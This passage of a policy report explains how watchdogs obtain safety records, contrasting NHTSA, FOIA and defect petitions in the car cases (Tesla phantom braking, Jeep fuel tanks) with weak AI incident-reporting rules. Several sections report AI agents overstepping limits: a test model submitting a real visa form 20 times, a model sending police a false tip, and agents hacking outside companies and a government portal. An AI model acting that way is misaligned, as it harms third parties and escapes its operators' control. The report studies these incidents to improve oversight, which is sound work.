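# How independent watchdogs can obtain safety data from AI developers: lessons from car safety

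## Where safety records are kept and who can demand them

Car makers usually learn that a part is failing before anyone else. Drivers complain to them, dealers send in warranty claims, lawyers write about injured clients, and engineers test the broken parts. Since 1966 the US Congress has passed laws that require makers to give some of this information to a federal regulator, and some of it then reaches the public. Consumer groups, reporters and researchers have used those laws for decades to expose defects and push for recalls.

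Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold comparable material: logs of what a model did, write-ups of tests that went wrong, and emails to the owners of systems that a model broke into. Far fewer laws require them to disclose it.

A watchdog, meaning a non-profit group, journalist or researcher with no power to make a company answer, must first work out who holds a copy of the record. It has no general right to records held by the company, which can refuse a request. Public records laws, however, give outsiders a claim on a regulator's files. Papers that the parties file in a lawsuit are normally open to the public unless a judge seals them, but much of what the two sides give each other is never filed. The people harmed can share whatever they have, such as a repair bill, screenshot or server log, unless they promised silence in a settlement.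 One crash can leave copies in all four places, so a watchdog refused by one holder may still get the record from another.

### Two laws in a row

Most of the car cases depend on two separate laws. The first requires the company to give data to a regulator, and the second requires the regulator to give data to the public. Either step can fail.

Suppose a van maker gets forty reports of a sliding door opening on the road, and nobody has been hurt. The reporting law covers only deaths and injuries, so the maker keeps the reports in its own files. A watchdog that asks the regulator for all its records on the doors is truthfully told that there are none. If a child then falls out and breaks an arm, the law applies, and the maker sends the regulator the forty reports along with its own tests of the latch, marking every page of the tests confidential. When the watchdog asks again, it receives the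 complaints, but the test results are blacked out.

The watchdog fails to get the latch tests both times, but the remedies differ. After the first refusal, suing won't help because no court can make the regulator release tests it never received. Only a wider reporting rule, or a regulator willing to request the tests, would help. After the second, the watchdog can sue, and a judge can read the blacked-out pages and order the regulator to release them.

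To tell whether an AI bill will give the public safety data, a reader has to check both that developers must report to the government and that the public can obtain the reports. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, meets only the first condition. Developers must report the most serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the state's public records law does not cover those reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

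### What the car regulator can compel

For cars, the first step goes through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation agency that regulates vehicle safety. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) screens complaints from the public and investigates suspected defects. The powers to investigate and demand records formally belong to the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates them to NHTSA. Most of them are in section 30166 of title 49 of the U.S. Code.

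Federal officials may inspect and copy any record related to the vehicle safety laws, enter factories, and impound a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours. They may order "any person", not only car makers, to answer specific questions under oath, and they may subpoena documents and witnesses. If the recipient refuses, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and anyone who defies that order can be punished for contempt. In 2015 Congress raised the maximum fines to $21,000 per violation and $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustments for inflation.

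ODI usually uses an information request, a letter that legally obliges a manufacturer to answer questions and hand over records. Congress told the Secretary to write rules requiring a senior safety official at the company to certify that the reply contains no untrue statement of a material fact and is not misleading because of anything it omits.

Vehicle and tire makers must also regularly send NHTSA early warning reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and claims, without waiting for a letter requesting them. They must do so even if a court order keeps a settlement secret. But the early warning rules cannot make a company submit information it does not possess, so a maker does not have to report something it never counted.

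Under one subsection of 30166, a manufacturer that writes to its dealers or to owners about a defect must send NHTSA a copy, and NHTSA must post that copy on a public website with a searchable index, without anyone having to file a request. By contrast, Congress restricted one of the ways the Secretary could release early warning reports.

All these powers belong to the government. A watchdog can only ask NHTSA to use them, and the U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* gives "any interested person" a formal way to ask.

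### What the Freedom of Information Act gives

For records that a federal agency already holds, the second step is usually a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in title 5 of the U.S. Code. "Any person" may file one without giving a reason, but the request must reasonably describe the records and follow the agency's published rules. FOIA covers executive branch agencies. It does not cover Congress, the federal courts, state governments (which have their own records laws) or private companies, so a FOIA request to OpenAI would have no legal force.

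The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply. If it agrees, it must then release the documents "promptly", which can mean much later. In unusual circumstances, such as a very large search or a need to consult another agency, it can take ten more working days to decide, or longer if it offers the requester a chance to narrow the request or agree on another timetable. A requester who is refused can appeal inside the agency, which has another 20 working days to rule. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester may go straight to court.

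Journalists can ask for faster treatment of a records request by showing an urgent need to inform the public about federal government activity. A story about what NHTSA did with a complaint fits that standard better than a story about what the car maker did.

In court, the rules favour the requester, at least formally. The judge reviews the agency's decision afresh and may read the disputed pages in private, and the agency must justify what it withheld. A requester who substantially prevails may recover legal fees.

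FOIA has nine exemptions, the legal grounds on which an agency may withhold a record. Four matter most for safety data that comes from companies:

- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute tells the agency to keep secret.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that came from outside the government.
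- Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations and its lawyers' advice.

If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part, and must normally mark how much it cut and which exemption it applied.

A reader can tell whether the sponsors of a draft AI law intend to use Exemption 3 to withhold the reports by searching the bill for "section 552(b)(3)". A statute passed since late 2009 qualifies for the exemption only if it expressly cites that paragraph. Exemption 4 can't be checked this way, because it can apply to anything a company submits, whatever the bill contains. Its scope has depended on how courts interpret the word "confidential".

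### What counts as an AI incident

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it 20 times across May and August. All the applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the department's systems were never compromised and that Anthropic reported the episode itself.

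That was very probably an incident by the federal government's definition. The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. It can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects no outsider. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

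The agencies leave out misbehaviour that an attacker caused, for instance by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. They also separate control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without being told to causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

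State law uses a far narrower term. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of "critical safety incidents". According to Bot Mutiny, the New York definition includes loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if either causes death or bodily injury. Twenty stray visa forms would fall far short of that definition. More serious incidents apparently do not qualify either. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the bar in state law, and their examples include agents that hacked outside companies.

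A watchdog needs the broad definition because it includes tests that went wrong but harmed nobody. Such tests can warn of later harm, as the forty reports about the van door did before the child fell out. Hoefer makes the same case for near-misses, because a single odd event is easy to dismiss, but many reports together can show which controls keep failing and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

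### Whether federal law requires a report

In the September 2026 Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad requirement in US law that developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. Narrower duties do exist. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. But a developer may have no clear duty to tell the public if a model misbehaves in a test without exposing data or affecting investors or customers.

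In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, declared that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, notes that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance that was entirely voluntary. By mid-November the task force was advising agencies to limit companies' liability for twelve months to encourage voluntary reporting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor that runs a news page, so its account deserves some caution.

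Congress is considering bills on AI incident reporting but has not enacted one. A bill that reached the House in June would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Under this bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events that include a model's attempts to evade control or resist shutdown, with fines of up to $2 million, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої*, 2026). On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described three more sweeping bills, all still proposals, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also reported that the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those audits should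 produce new records, but FOIA doesn't cover a private auditor's files, just as it doesn't cover the developer's own.

The position Reuters described still held in early December 2026. Fischer and Presta, writing seven weeks after the task force's declaration, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A developer that kept quiet about a harmless test failure might anger the White House, but it would be hard to identify any statute it had broken.

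News of incidents still gets out, but in a less orderly way. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, lists the sources as independent research, disclosures by AI firms, companies that rogue agents breached, and government evaluators, but not mandatory reports to a regulator. When the developer is the source, it also chooses when to disclose. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

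### Five questions for any tool

A watchdog can use the same five questions to judge a petition, a complaints database, a reporting law or a lawsuit. Anthropic's visa applications illustrate each question.

1. Does a record have to exist? A car maker must tell NHTSA about a death or serious injury that someone blames on a defect in its vehicle. No general federal statute obliged Anthropic to write up what its model did with the visa form.
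2. Who holds it? Anthropic has the model's logs. The State Department should have the applications, and since October 8 it should also have some record of what Anthropic told it.
3. Who can demand it? No watchdog can make Anthropic hand over the logs. Anyone can ask the State Department for its share under FOIA.
4. What can the holder black out? The department could cite Exemption 4 for technical details that Anthropic supplied in confidence. It might try Exemption 3 as well, because immigration law makes visa records confidential.
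5. How long does it take? FOIA's 20 working days begin when the request arrives, but the longer wait may come before anyone knows there is something to request. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. Until then they had the tip, and no word from Anthropic that a model had written it.

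## Collecting complaints from the people affected

The Philadelphia police could not tell that an AI model had written the tip they received. A driver whose car malfunctions, by contrast, knows which car it was and roughly what it did. NHTSA collects drivers' complaints in a database that anyone can search, so a watchdog can look for defects without first requesting data from the carmaker or the regulator.

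### What a complaint contains

NHTSA calls its complaint form a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, but non-owners can file one too, including safety groups, lawyers, police officers, insurers and members of Congress. According to NHTSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), the form has fields for the complainant's contact details and the vehicle's make, model, year and identification number, which is unique to each car. It also has fields for the date of the incident, the speed and mileage at the time, the parts that failed, any crash or fire, and the number of people hurt or killed. Complainants can describe what happened in a free-text box, and some attach photos, repair invoices or police reports.

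Before a complaint goes online, staff remove personal information. They also delete offensive language and add disclaimers, as NHTSA's redaction manual requires (NHTSA, 2016). A reporter can therefore read the complaint but has no phone number to call to check it. NHTSA keeps the contact details and may pass them to the manufacturer if the complainant agrees.

Watchdogs can get these complaints without a FOIA request. NHTSA's *Electronic Reading Room* offers a search page and a download of the whole complaint database, which NHTSA updates daily, according to the federal government's data catalogue. An inter-university archive in Ann Arbor, Michigan, also holds a copy of NHTSA's *Complaints* (2025), so the older entries would survive if the agency took its site down.

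### How ODI screens complaints

NHTSA received 75,267 complaints in 2019. According to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the ODI team responsible for each manufacturer reads that company's complaints every day. Staff drop complaints that are unrelated to safety, such as poor upholstery, or unrelated to the vehicle, such as a bad road surface. In 2019 that left 32,482 for closer review. NHTSA (2023) told one complainant that it receives too many complaints to answer them all.

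When several complaints seem to describe the same fault, an investigator scores it on a grid of severity and frequency. Severity covers how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether the driver would notice it in time. ODI measures frequency as a rate, not a raw count. In NHTSA's published sample grid, a fault that could kill without warning reaches the red zone at the second of five frequency levels, while one that causes only minor injuries never reaches it, however common it is. A watchdog may therefore have a stronger case with a few dozen complaints about lost steering than with a thousand about a milder fault.

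Formal investigations are rare, and ODI opened only 37 in 2019. NHTSA says this is because makers often agree to a recall while still in talks with the agency. These early agreements may fix cars sooner, but they are less useful to a watchdog, because a formal investigation comes with a public file of letters and replies.

In *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015), the Transportation Department's own auditors, the Office of Inspector General, found the screening much weaker than NHTSA's description suggests. One employee did the first reading of every complaint, about 330 a day. Other duties took up half of the employee's time, which left only seconds for each complaint. About 90% of complaints went no further. The employee estimated that between half and three-quarters of complaints named the wrong part, and that a quarter gave too little information to show whether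 there was a safety problem. Eight colleagues did the second reading, and they recorded no reason for 57% of their rejections in one three-month period in 2013.

Outsiders sometimes made better use of complaints than NHTSA did. In 2007, after a fatal crash, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about the ignition switch that GM did not recall until 2014. Two ODI employees read the trooper's report but missed the connection.

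After the audit, NHTSA proposed changes to its complaint screening, as the DOT Office of Inspector General later recorded, and in 2016 it began restructuring ODI. The 2019 figures imply that about 43% of complaints got a closer look by then, compared with 10% before, though the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. But a later audit by the same office, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that 41% of ODI's records of potential defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks, had no priority score. Preliminary evaluations, the first stage of a formal investigation, were supposed to take 120 days, but those the auditors sampled from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 617 days. Seven of the 13 evaluations they checked lacked at least one document that should have been on the public website.

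Complaints that ODI overlooks remain in the public database, which is the best reason for a watchdog to read the complaints directly instead of waiting for ODI to notice a pattern.

### Tesla's unexpected braking

In 2021 Tesla owners began complaining to NHTSA about "phantom braking", in which their cars braked sharply on the highway with nothing in the way. In May of that year Tesla had started to drop radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in North America and to rely mainly on cameras. The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), published in early February, found no more than five such complaints in NHTSA's data in any month from April to September 2021 and 13 in October, according to the car news site The Drive. Complaints rose sharply after that, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety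 probe* (2022) reported another sharp rise after the Post's article came out.

| Period | Complaints | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2020 to October 2021 | 34 | 1.5 |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | 107 | 36 |
| Two weeks after the article | about 250 | over 500 |

Complaint counts can rise just because there are more cars on the road. The Post therefore also calculated the share of complaints about braking, which extra sales alone would not raise, since they should bring more complaints of every kind. Since November, phantom braking had accounted for 107 of 189 complaints (57%) about the models the Post studied, including 20 of 22 about the 2022 Model 3. The reporters also interviewed owners, one of whom confirmed having filed a complaint. These interviews made up for some of the information NHTSA had redacted.

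On February 16, two weeks after the article, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 416,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) counted 354 complaints in nine months, with no crashes or injuries reported. It listed each complaint's ID number, so anyone could look it up. The article probably wasn't the only reason for the investigation. NHTSA told the Post before publication that it was already discussing the complaints with Tesla, and later wrote that a trend dating from November had prompted the investigation.

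The investigation also gave NHTSA access to Tesla's own records, which no independent watchdog could have demanded. By May 4 the agency had 758 complaints, and it sent Tesla an information request (NHTSA, 2022). It asked for every related complaint, field report and lawsuit that Tesla knew of, with the video and data logs for each. It also asked for all of Tesla's tests and analyses, including drafts and planned work, and the company's own assessment of the cause.

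But a watchdog could read NHTSA's questions, which sometimes revealed part of the answers. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a follow-up letter, NHTSA asked for braking data on 148 clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns". The question referred back to the agency's earlier demand for Tesla's internal tests and investigations. The letter suggests that Tesla had reviewed recordings and accepted that at least 148 showed a car slowing for no reason.

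NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, more than four years after opening it, without a recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a typical event as a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, which the driver overrode with the accelerator. The agency identified no collisions. Tesla had sent out two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA judged the hazard low but said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

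The reporters were right that complaints were surging, and partly right about the radar, since NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data corresponded with the switch to cameras. But the complaint counts could not establish whether the cars were dangerous.

### What complaint counts leave out

NHTSA does not verify individual complaints. The Inquirer's article mentions at least one report of an injury from phantom braking, yet NHTSA's opening and closing summaries both list zero injuries. The two summaries also give different complaint counts for February 16, 2022, with 354 in the opening summary and 314 in the closing one, and no explanation. A watchdog that publishes a count should also publish its search terms and the complaint ID numbers so that others can repeat the work.

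Publicity is a bigger problem. Complaints about Teslas rose fifteenfold in the fortnight after the Post's article, surely because owners who had put up with the fault learned that other people had it and that there was somewhere to report it. NHTSA noted that complaints tended to arrive around public events: a Tesla recall in late 2021, the opening of the investigation, and press coverage. Complaints made before any publicity are therefore the most valuable. Even the Post's figure of 107 doesn't fully meet that test, because complaints had begun rising within days of the recall, which concerned a software glitch that could itself cause phantom braking.

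Then there is the missing denominator. A total of 354 complaints about 416,000 cars is fewer than one per thousand, and that figure means little without the rate for similar cars or the number of miles driven. NHTSA could get the production figures from Tesla, along with Tesla's own tally of reports. By the end the agency had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731, for 695,000 vehicles. That makes 1.7 reports per thousand cars in NHTSA's files and 37 per thousand in Tesla's. (Some cars may account for several reports, so 37 per thousand is not the share of cars affected.)

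The company had about 22 complaints for every one that reached the regulator. A watchdog that finds only a few complaints about a fault should not conclude that the fault is rare.

### Complaints about AI

The nearest official counterpart for AI is the complaint database of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes consumer complaints about almost any business. In 2025 it held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, which is based on documents obtained through a public records request. The complaints covered deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content. In one of the records that the FTC (2025) released, a paying ChatGPT customer reported losing months of work and accused OpenAI of keeping data it claimed to have deleted. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*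 describes complaints obtained through a separate public records request, including some in which ChatGPT users reported mental health problems.

These complaints are useful as testimony. A reporter can learn from them what kinds of harm to look for, and a lawyer might recognise a client's experience. But there are far too few for the sort of analysis the Post did. OpenAI said ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by then, and most of them have probably never thought of writing to the FTC. OpenAI must have far more complaints in its own support system, as Tesla did, but nobody outside the company can say whether it has 20 times as many or 20,000.

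Complaints to the FTC are also harder to access. The FTC built its database to guide law enforcement and does not post the text of complaints for the public to download. A watchdog has to file a FOIA request and wait for a snapshot of the data, and it would have to keep filing to follow a trend from month to month. Companies do not have to respond to individual complaints made to either the FTC or NHTSA, but NHTSA's ODI has a routine for turning a cluster of complaints into a letter that the company must answer.

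Outside government, anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Submissions go into a queue, the project has a guide for its editors, and the whole collection is free to download. Unlike NHTSA's database, it records the whole surge of Tesla complaints as a single incident. Hundreds of drivers complained to NHTSA, the Post counted their complaints, and someone then filed the Post's article as part of the evidence for the entry. Researchers can therefore learn little about how often something goes wrong by counting entries in such a database.

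The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also runs an AI incidents monitor, which uses software to pick incidents out of news coverage. Companies don't have to respond to entries in either collection. Both are useful for finding precedents for a known type of failure, or all the press coverage of one event, but much less useful for discovering problems that no reporter has yet noticed. NHTSA's database is valuable to watchdogs mainly because it lets them discover such problems.

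California's SB 53 created a narrower official channel. Members of the public, as well as developers, can use it to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), but few users will witness anything that meets the law's definition of such an incident.

Users see only what reaches their screen or accounts, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, an agent deleting files or spending money without permission, or an answer containing a stranger's data. Their evidence of these incidents can be better than a driver's, because a chatbot user can often save the conversation word for word, while a Tesla owner describes the braking from memory. But the transcript may not show which version of the model produced the answer, what hidden instructions it was following, or what an agent did out of the user's sight.

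A watchdog could collect such complaints itself. It should use a form with fixed fields, as NHTSA does, because free-text emails are hard to compare. The form should have fields for the date and time, the product and model name, the task, the harm and the saved conversation. The watchdog should also ask users whether it may contact them again and whether it may show the complaint to the developer. It would have to remove names and private details before publishing anything.

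Complaints work less well when an AI agent harms someone who isn't its user. The owner of a hacked server may find the damage without knowing that a model caused it, or whose model it was, because an intruder leaves nothing like a vehicle identification number. The State Department also couldn't have known from the 20 visa forms alone that they came from an Anthropic test.

If an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own test system and never gets out, no outsider has anything to complain about. The only witnesses are the company's staff and perhaps a contractor. Even a well-designed complaint database for AI would miss these cases.

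## Petitioning the car regulator to investigate

NHTSA doesn't have to answer a driver's complaint, but it must grant or deny a defect petition, which is a formal request to investigate a suspected vehicle defect. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons. A watchdog that finds a pattern in the complaint database or elsewhere can use a petition to make the agency examine it.

### What a petition must contain

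Section 30162 of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets a petitioner ask the Secretary of Transportation to start work on a new vehicle safety standard, or to decide whether to order a manufacturer to notify owners of a defect and fix it. The petition must state the facts that the petitioner believes make the standard or order necessary, and briefly describe what the Secretary should order. The section does not require a lawyer, test results or proof of owning the car.

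NHTSA enforces the few formal requirements in its rules. In September 2019, Brian Sparks wrote to the agency about Teslas that had allegedly sped up by themselves, citing 110 incidents. The letter lacked a name and address, so NHTSA did not count it as a petition. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), Sparks filed a valid petition that December.

### How NHTSA decides

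NHTSA staff begin with a technical review. Under NHTSA's petition rules, they may rely on the petition and information the agency already has, or collect more. They can also hold a public meeting, where outsiders may present evidence but nobody cross-examines witnesses. NHTSA keeps a transcript of the meeting, which would give a watchdog another public record.

The Administrator then grants or denies the petition, and may consider the agency's resources, its priorities and its chances of winning a lawsuit over the resulting order. NHTSA can therefore deny a petition about a real defect because it prefers to use its staff on other work.

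Under an earlier version of the rules, the test was whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that NHTSA would issue the requested order after investigating. The current wording dates from 1995 and leaves that phrase out, but in practice the agency still makes a similar prediction. In 2026, for example, it denied a petition about Tesla door releases, explaining that further investigation was unlikely to find a safety defect.

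The U.S. Code gives the Secretary 120 days from filing to decide on a petition. If NHTSA denies it, the agency's rules require a notice with reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, within another 45 days. Section 30162 sets no penalty for missing the 120-day limit, and NHTSA often takes much longer.

### What a petition makes the company hand over

When NHTSA grants a defect petition, ODI opens an investigation. A grant does not mean the agency has found a defect. It is useful to a watchdog mainly because ODI will normally send the maker an information request.

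ODI can also send such a letter while it is still deciding whether to grant a petition. In March 2023 it received a petition arguing that the controls in Teslas made drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. On May 15, long before it ruled on the petition, NHTSA (2023) sent Tesla a letter with nine requests. As in the phantom braking case, the agency demanded data logs and internal tests, here on one-pedal driving, in which lifting off the accelerator slows the car without the brake pedal. It also asked for separate counts of complaints, social media posts, reports from dealers, crashes, claims and lawsuits. Tesla had until June 14 to reply or risk fines. Inflation adjustments had by then raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations to about $131.6 million.

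The letter also required Tesla to list any document it withheld as legally privileged, along with the document's date, its subject, who sent and received it, and why the privilege applied. If Tesla claimed that something was confidential business information, it had to mark the passages and supply a second copy with only those passages blacked out.

The public file should contain NHTSA's questions and a readable version of the answers, but sometimes it contains only the questions. InsideEVs reported that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire first response during the 2021 investigation of its Autopilot driver assistance system. NHTSA's (2024) index for the later stage of that investigation lists the agency's letters alongside memos recording that material had gone to its lawyers for a confidentiality review. A watchdog reading such a file can see what NHTSA asked and when Tesla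 replied, and can name the missing documents precisely in a records request.

### The Jeep Grand Cherokee

The Center for Auto Safety, a non-profit consumer group, petitioned NHTSA on October 2, 2009 to investigate and recall all Jeep Grand Cherokees from model years 1993 to 2004, about three million vehicles. Their plastic fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle and hung below the bumper. The Center argued that a car hitting the Jeep from behind could break the tank or tear off the pipe used to fill it.

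The Center worked from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), NHTSA's database of fatal crashes, which records whether a vehicle caught fire and which event in the crash did the most harm. Complaints would not have been enough to make the case. NHTSA found only 12 relevant complaints about the Jeeps, ten of them involving fires, and people killed in a fire can't file one.

The Center and NHTSA got very different totals out of the same database:

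| Who counted | Crashes | Deaths | What the count includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Auto Safety, 2009 | 172 | 254 | Fatal crashes involving these Jeeps and a fire, 1992 to 2008 |
| Center for Auto Safety, 2009 | 44 | 64 | Crashes in which fire was the most harmful event, with deaths in any vehicle |
| NHTSA, 2010 | 44 | 55 | Crashes in which fire was the most harmful event, with deaths in the Jeeps only |
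| NHTSA, 2010 | 10 | 13 | The same, but only where something struck the Jeep from behind |

The largest figure is almost 20 times the smallest, though nobody had miscounted. The 254 deaths include any caused by the impact of a head-on collision in a Jeep that then caught fire, and such deaths are not evidence about a tank at the back. NHTSA's count of ten crashes matched the defect that the Center alleged much more closely, but it may have been too low because it excluded any rear-end crash recorded in FARS with something other than fire as the most harmful event.

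This filter makes a large difference. The Center for Auto Safety's *White Paper on Concerns With Chrysler Recall of the Jeep Grand Cherokee* (2013) includes a count of rear-impact crashes through 2011 that also covers the Jeep Liberty. Fire was the most harmful event in 21 of the crashes, but 39 involved any fire. When NHTSA asked for a recall in June 2013, it cited 51 deaths. By then it was counting the Liberty and several more years of crashes, and it had probably also relaxed the most-harmful-event rule.

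A watchdog preparing a petition should give both the narrow count and the broad one. The regulator will work out the narrow count anyway, and a petitioner who has published only the broad count of 254 will then seem to have exaggerated.

NHTSA granted the petition on August 23, 2010, nearly 11 months after the Center filed it, even though the evidence of a defect was weak. The agency wrote that its first review neither supported nor ruled out a defect, and the manufacturers' early warning reports did not show that these Jeeps were over-represented in post-crash fires. It went ahead because it regards vehicle fires as a significant risk. The Center only had to persuade NHTSA to investigate, not prove the defect.

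Crash tests may have helped the petition succeed. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Jeep Grand Cherokee Fuel Tank*, the regulator granted it shortly after another federal agency, the Federal Highway Administration, drove a Ford Taurus into the back of a 1995 Grand Cherokee at 50 mph. The Jeep's fuel system failed and sprayed a fuel substitute into the air. The Highway Administration also drove a Taurus into Ford Explorers at 70 and 75 mph. Their tanks, which sit in front of the rear axle, were undamaged. The Center then commissioned two more Jeep tests at a private laboratory, and the fuel system failed in both, once at only 40 mph.

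### What Chrysler's answers revealed

Records of fatal fires were already public through FARS, but Chrysler supplied rates. According to the Center, data that Chrysler produced during the investigation showed that the Grand Cherokee was 21 times as likely as the Explorer to be in a fatal rear-impact crash in which fire did the most harm.

Chrysler also gave NHTSA a chart comparing the Jeep Grand Cherokee with other vehicles, adjusted for how many of each were on the road and for how long. The chart went into the public file, where the Center for Auto Safety could check it. Only the Honda Passport had a rate close to the Grand Cherokee's, and that rate was based on a single crash. The Center found a newspaper report of the crash, which said the Passport had crossed a highway median and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe head-on, so it did not belong on a chart of rear impacts. Without the Passport, the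 Grand Cherokee's rate was more than double that of any other vehicle shown.

The Center's paper also uses a unit that must be wrong. It gives the Grand Cherokee's rate as 4.4 crashes per hundred thousand vehicle-years, based on 12 crashes, which would mean the whole fleet of three million Jeeps had been on the road for about a month. The comparison between vehicles may still hold if the whole chart has the same error. Chrysler argued that there were too few crashes to draw firm conclusions. That was a fair point about the other vehicles, several of which had only one or two such crashes, but it weakened Chrysler's claim that they were just as dangerous as the Jeep.

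### The recall and the trailer hitch

In June 2012 NHTSA moved the investigation to its second, more detailed stage and added the Liberty and the older Jeep Cherokee. A year later it asked Chrysler to recall the 1993–2004 Grand Cherokee and the 2002–2007 Liberty. Chrysler at first refused, saying the vehicles were not defective. It argued that the fuel systems failed only in very violent crashes, that the Jeeps burned no more often than similar vehicles of their generation, and that they met the federal fuel system standard in force when it built them.

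The Center answered that Chrysler should have measured how much energy the Jeep absorbed and where, rather than the energy of the striking vehicle. It also questioned some of the crash speeds Chrysler used. For a 2012 crash in Georgia, Chrysler put the striking pickup at 65.8 mph, though the police report listed no speed and the limit was 55. The federal test in force when Chrysler built the Jeeps used a wide, flat barrier moving at 30 mph, which spread the force across the back of the vehicle, but a real car can slide under the bumper and hit the fuel tank.

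The Center seems to have had the stronger argument about energy. In one federal test, an Explorer took an impact with more than three times the energy of the Center's 40 mph Jeep test without leaking. This compares only one test of each vehicle, but it suggests that the tank's position mattered as well as the severity of the crash.

Later in June 2013 Chrysler agreed to a smaller recall that covered the 1993–1998 Grand Cherokees and the Libertys but left out the 1999–2004 Grand Cherokees. To repair the recalled cars, it would fit a trailer hitch, a steel towing attachment, behind the tank. The company said the hitch would give some extra protection in low-speed crashes, but did not define "low speed", and conceded that it would not help in faster ones.

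The Center objected that the hitch reached at most 1.2 inches below the bumper, while the tank hung down 8.5 inches. It also found and quoted a transcript of sworn testimony from François Castaing, who had been Chrysler's head of vehicle engineering when the company built the Grand Cherokee. Testifying in a 2011 lawsuit over one of these crashes, Castaing had said, in substance, that the tow package does not protect the tank. The Center asked NHTSA to crash-test Jeeps with the hitch fitted, as the agency had tested Ford's repair for the Pinto in the 1970s. In January 2014 NHTSA announced that it would close the investigation and let the hitch repair go ahead.

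The repairs went slowly. In July 2014 NHTSA sent Chrysler a special order, another compulsory demand for answers, and calculated from the company's production figures that making enough parts for the Grand Cherokees would take 4.7 years. By February 2015 Chrysler had repaired 12% of the recalled Jeeps. The Center for Auto Safety counted at least 29 deaths in fire crashes involving the Jeeps during 2013 and 2014, but this was its broad count, which includes people the fire may not have killed.

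The petition got the Center most of what a petition can get, including an investigation, Chrysler's comparison data and a partial recall, but it gave the Center no say over the repair.

### Why a petitioner can't appeal

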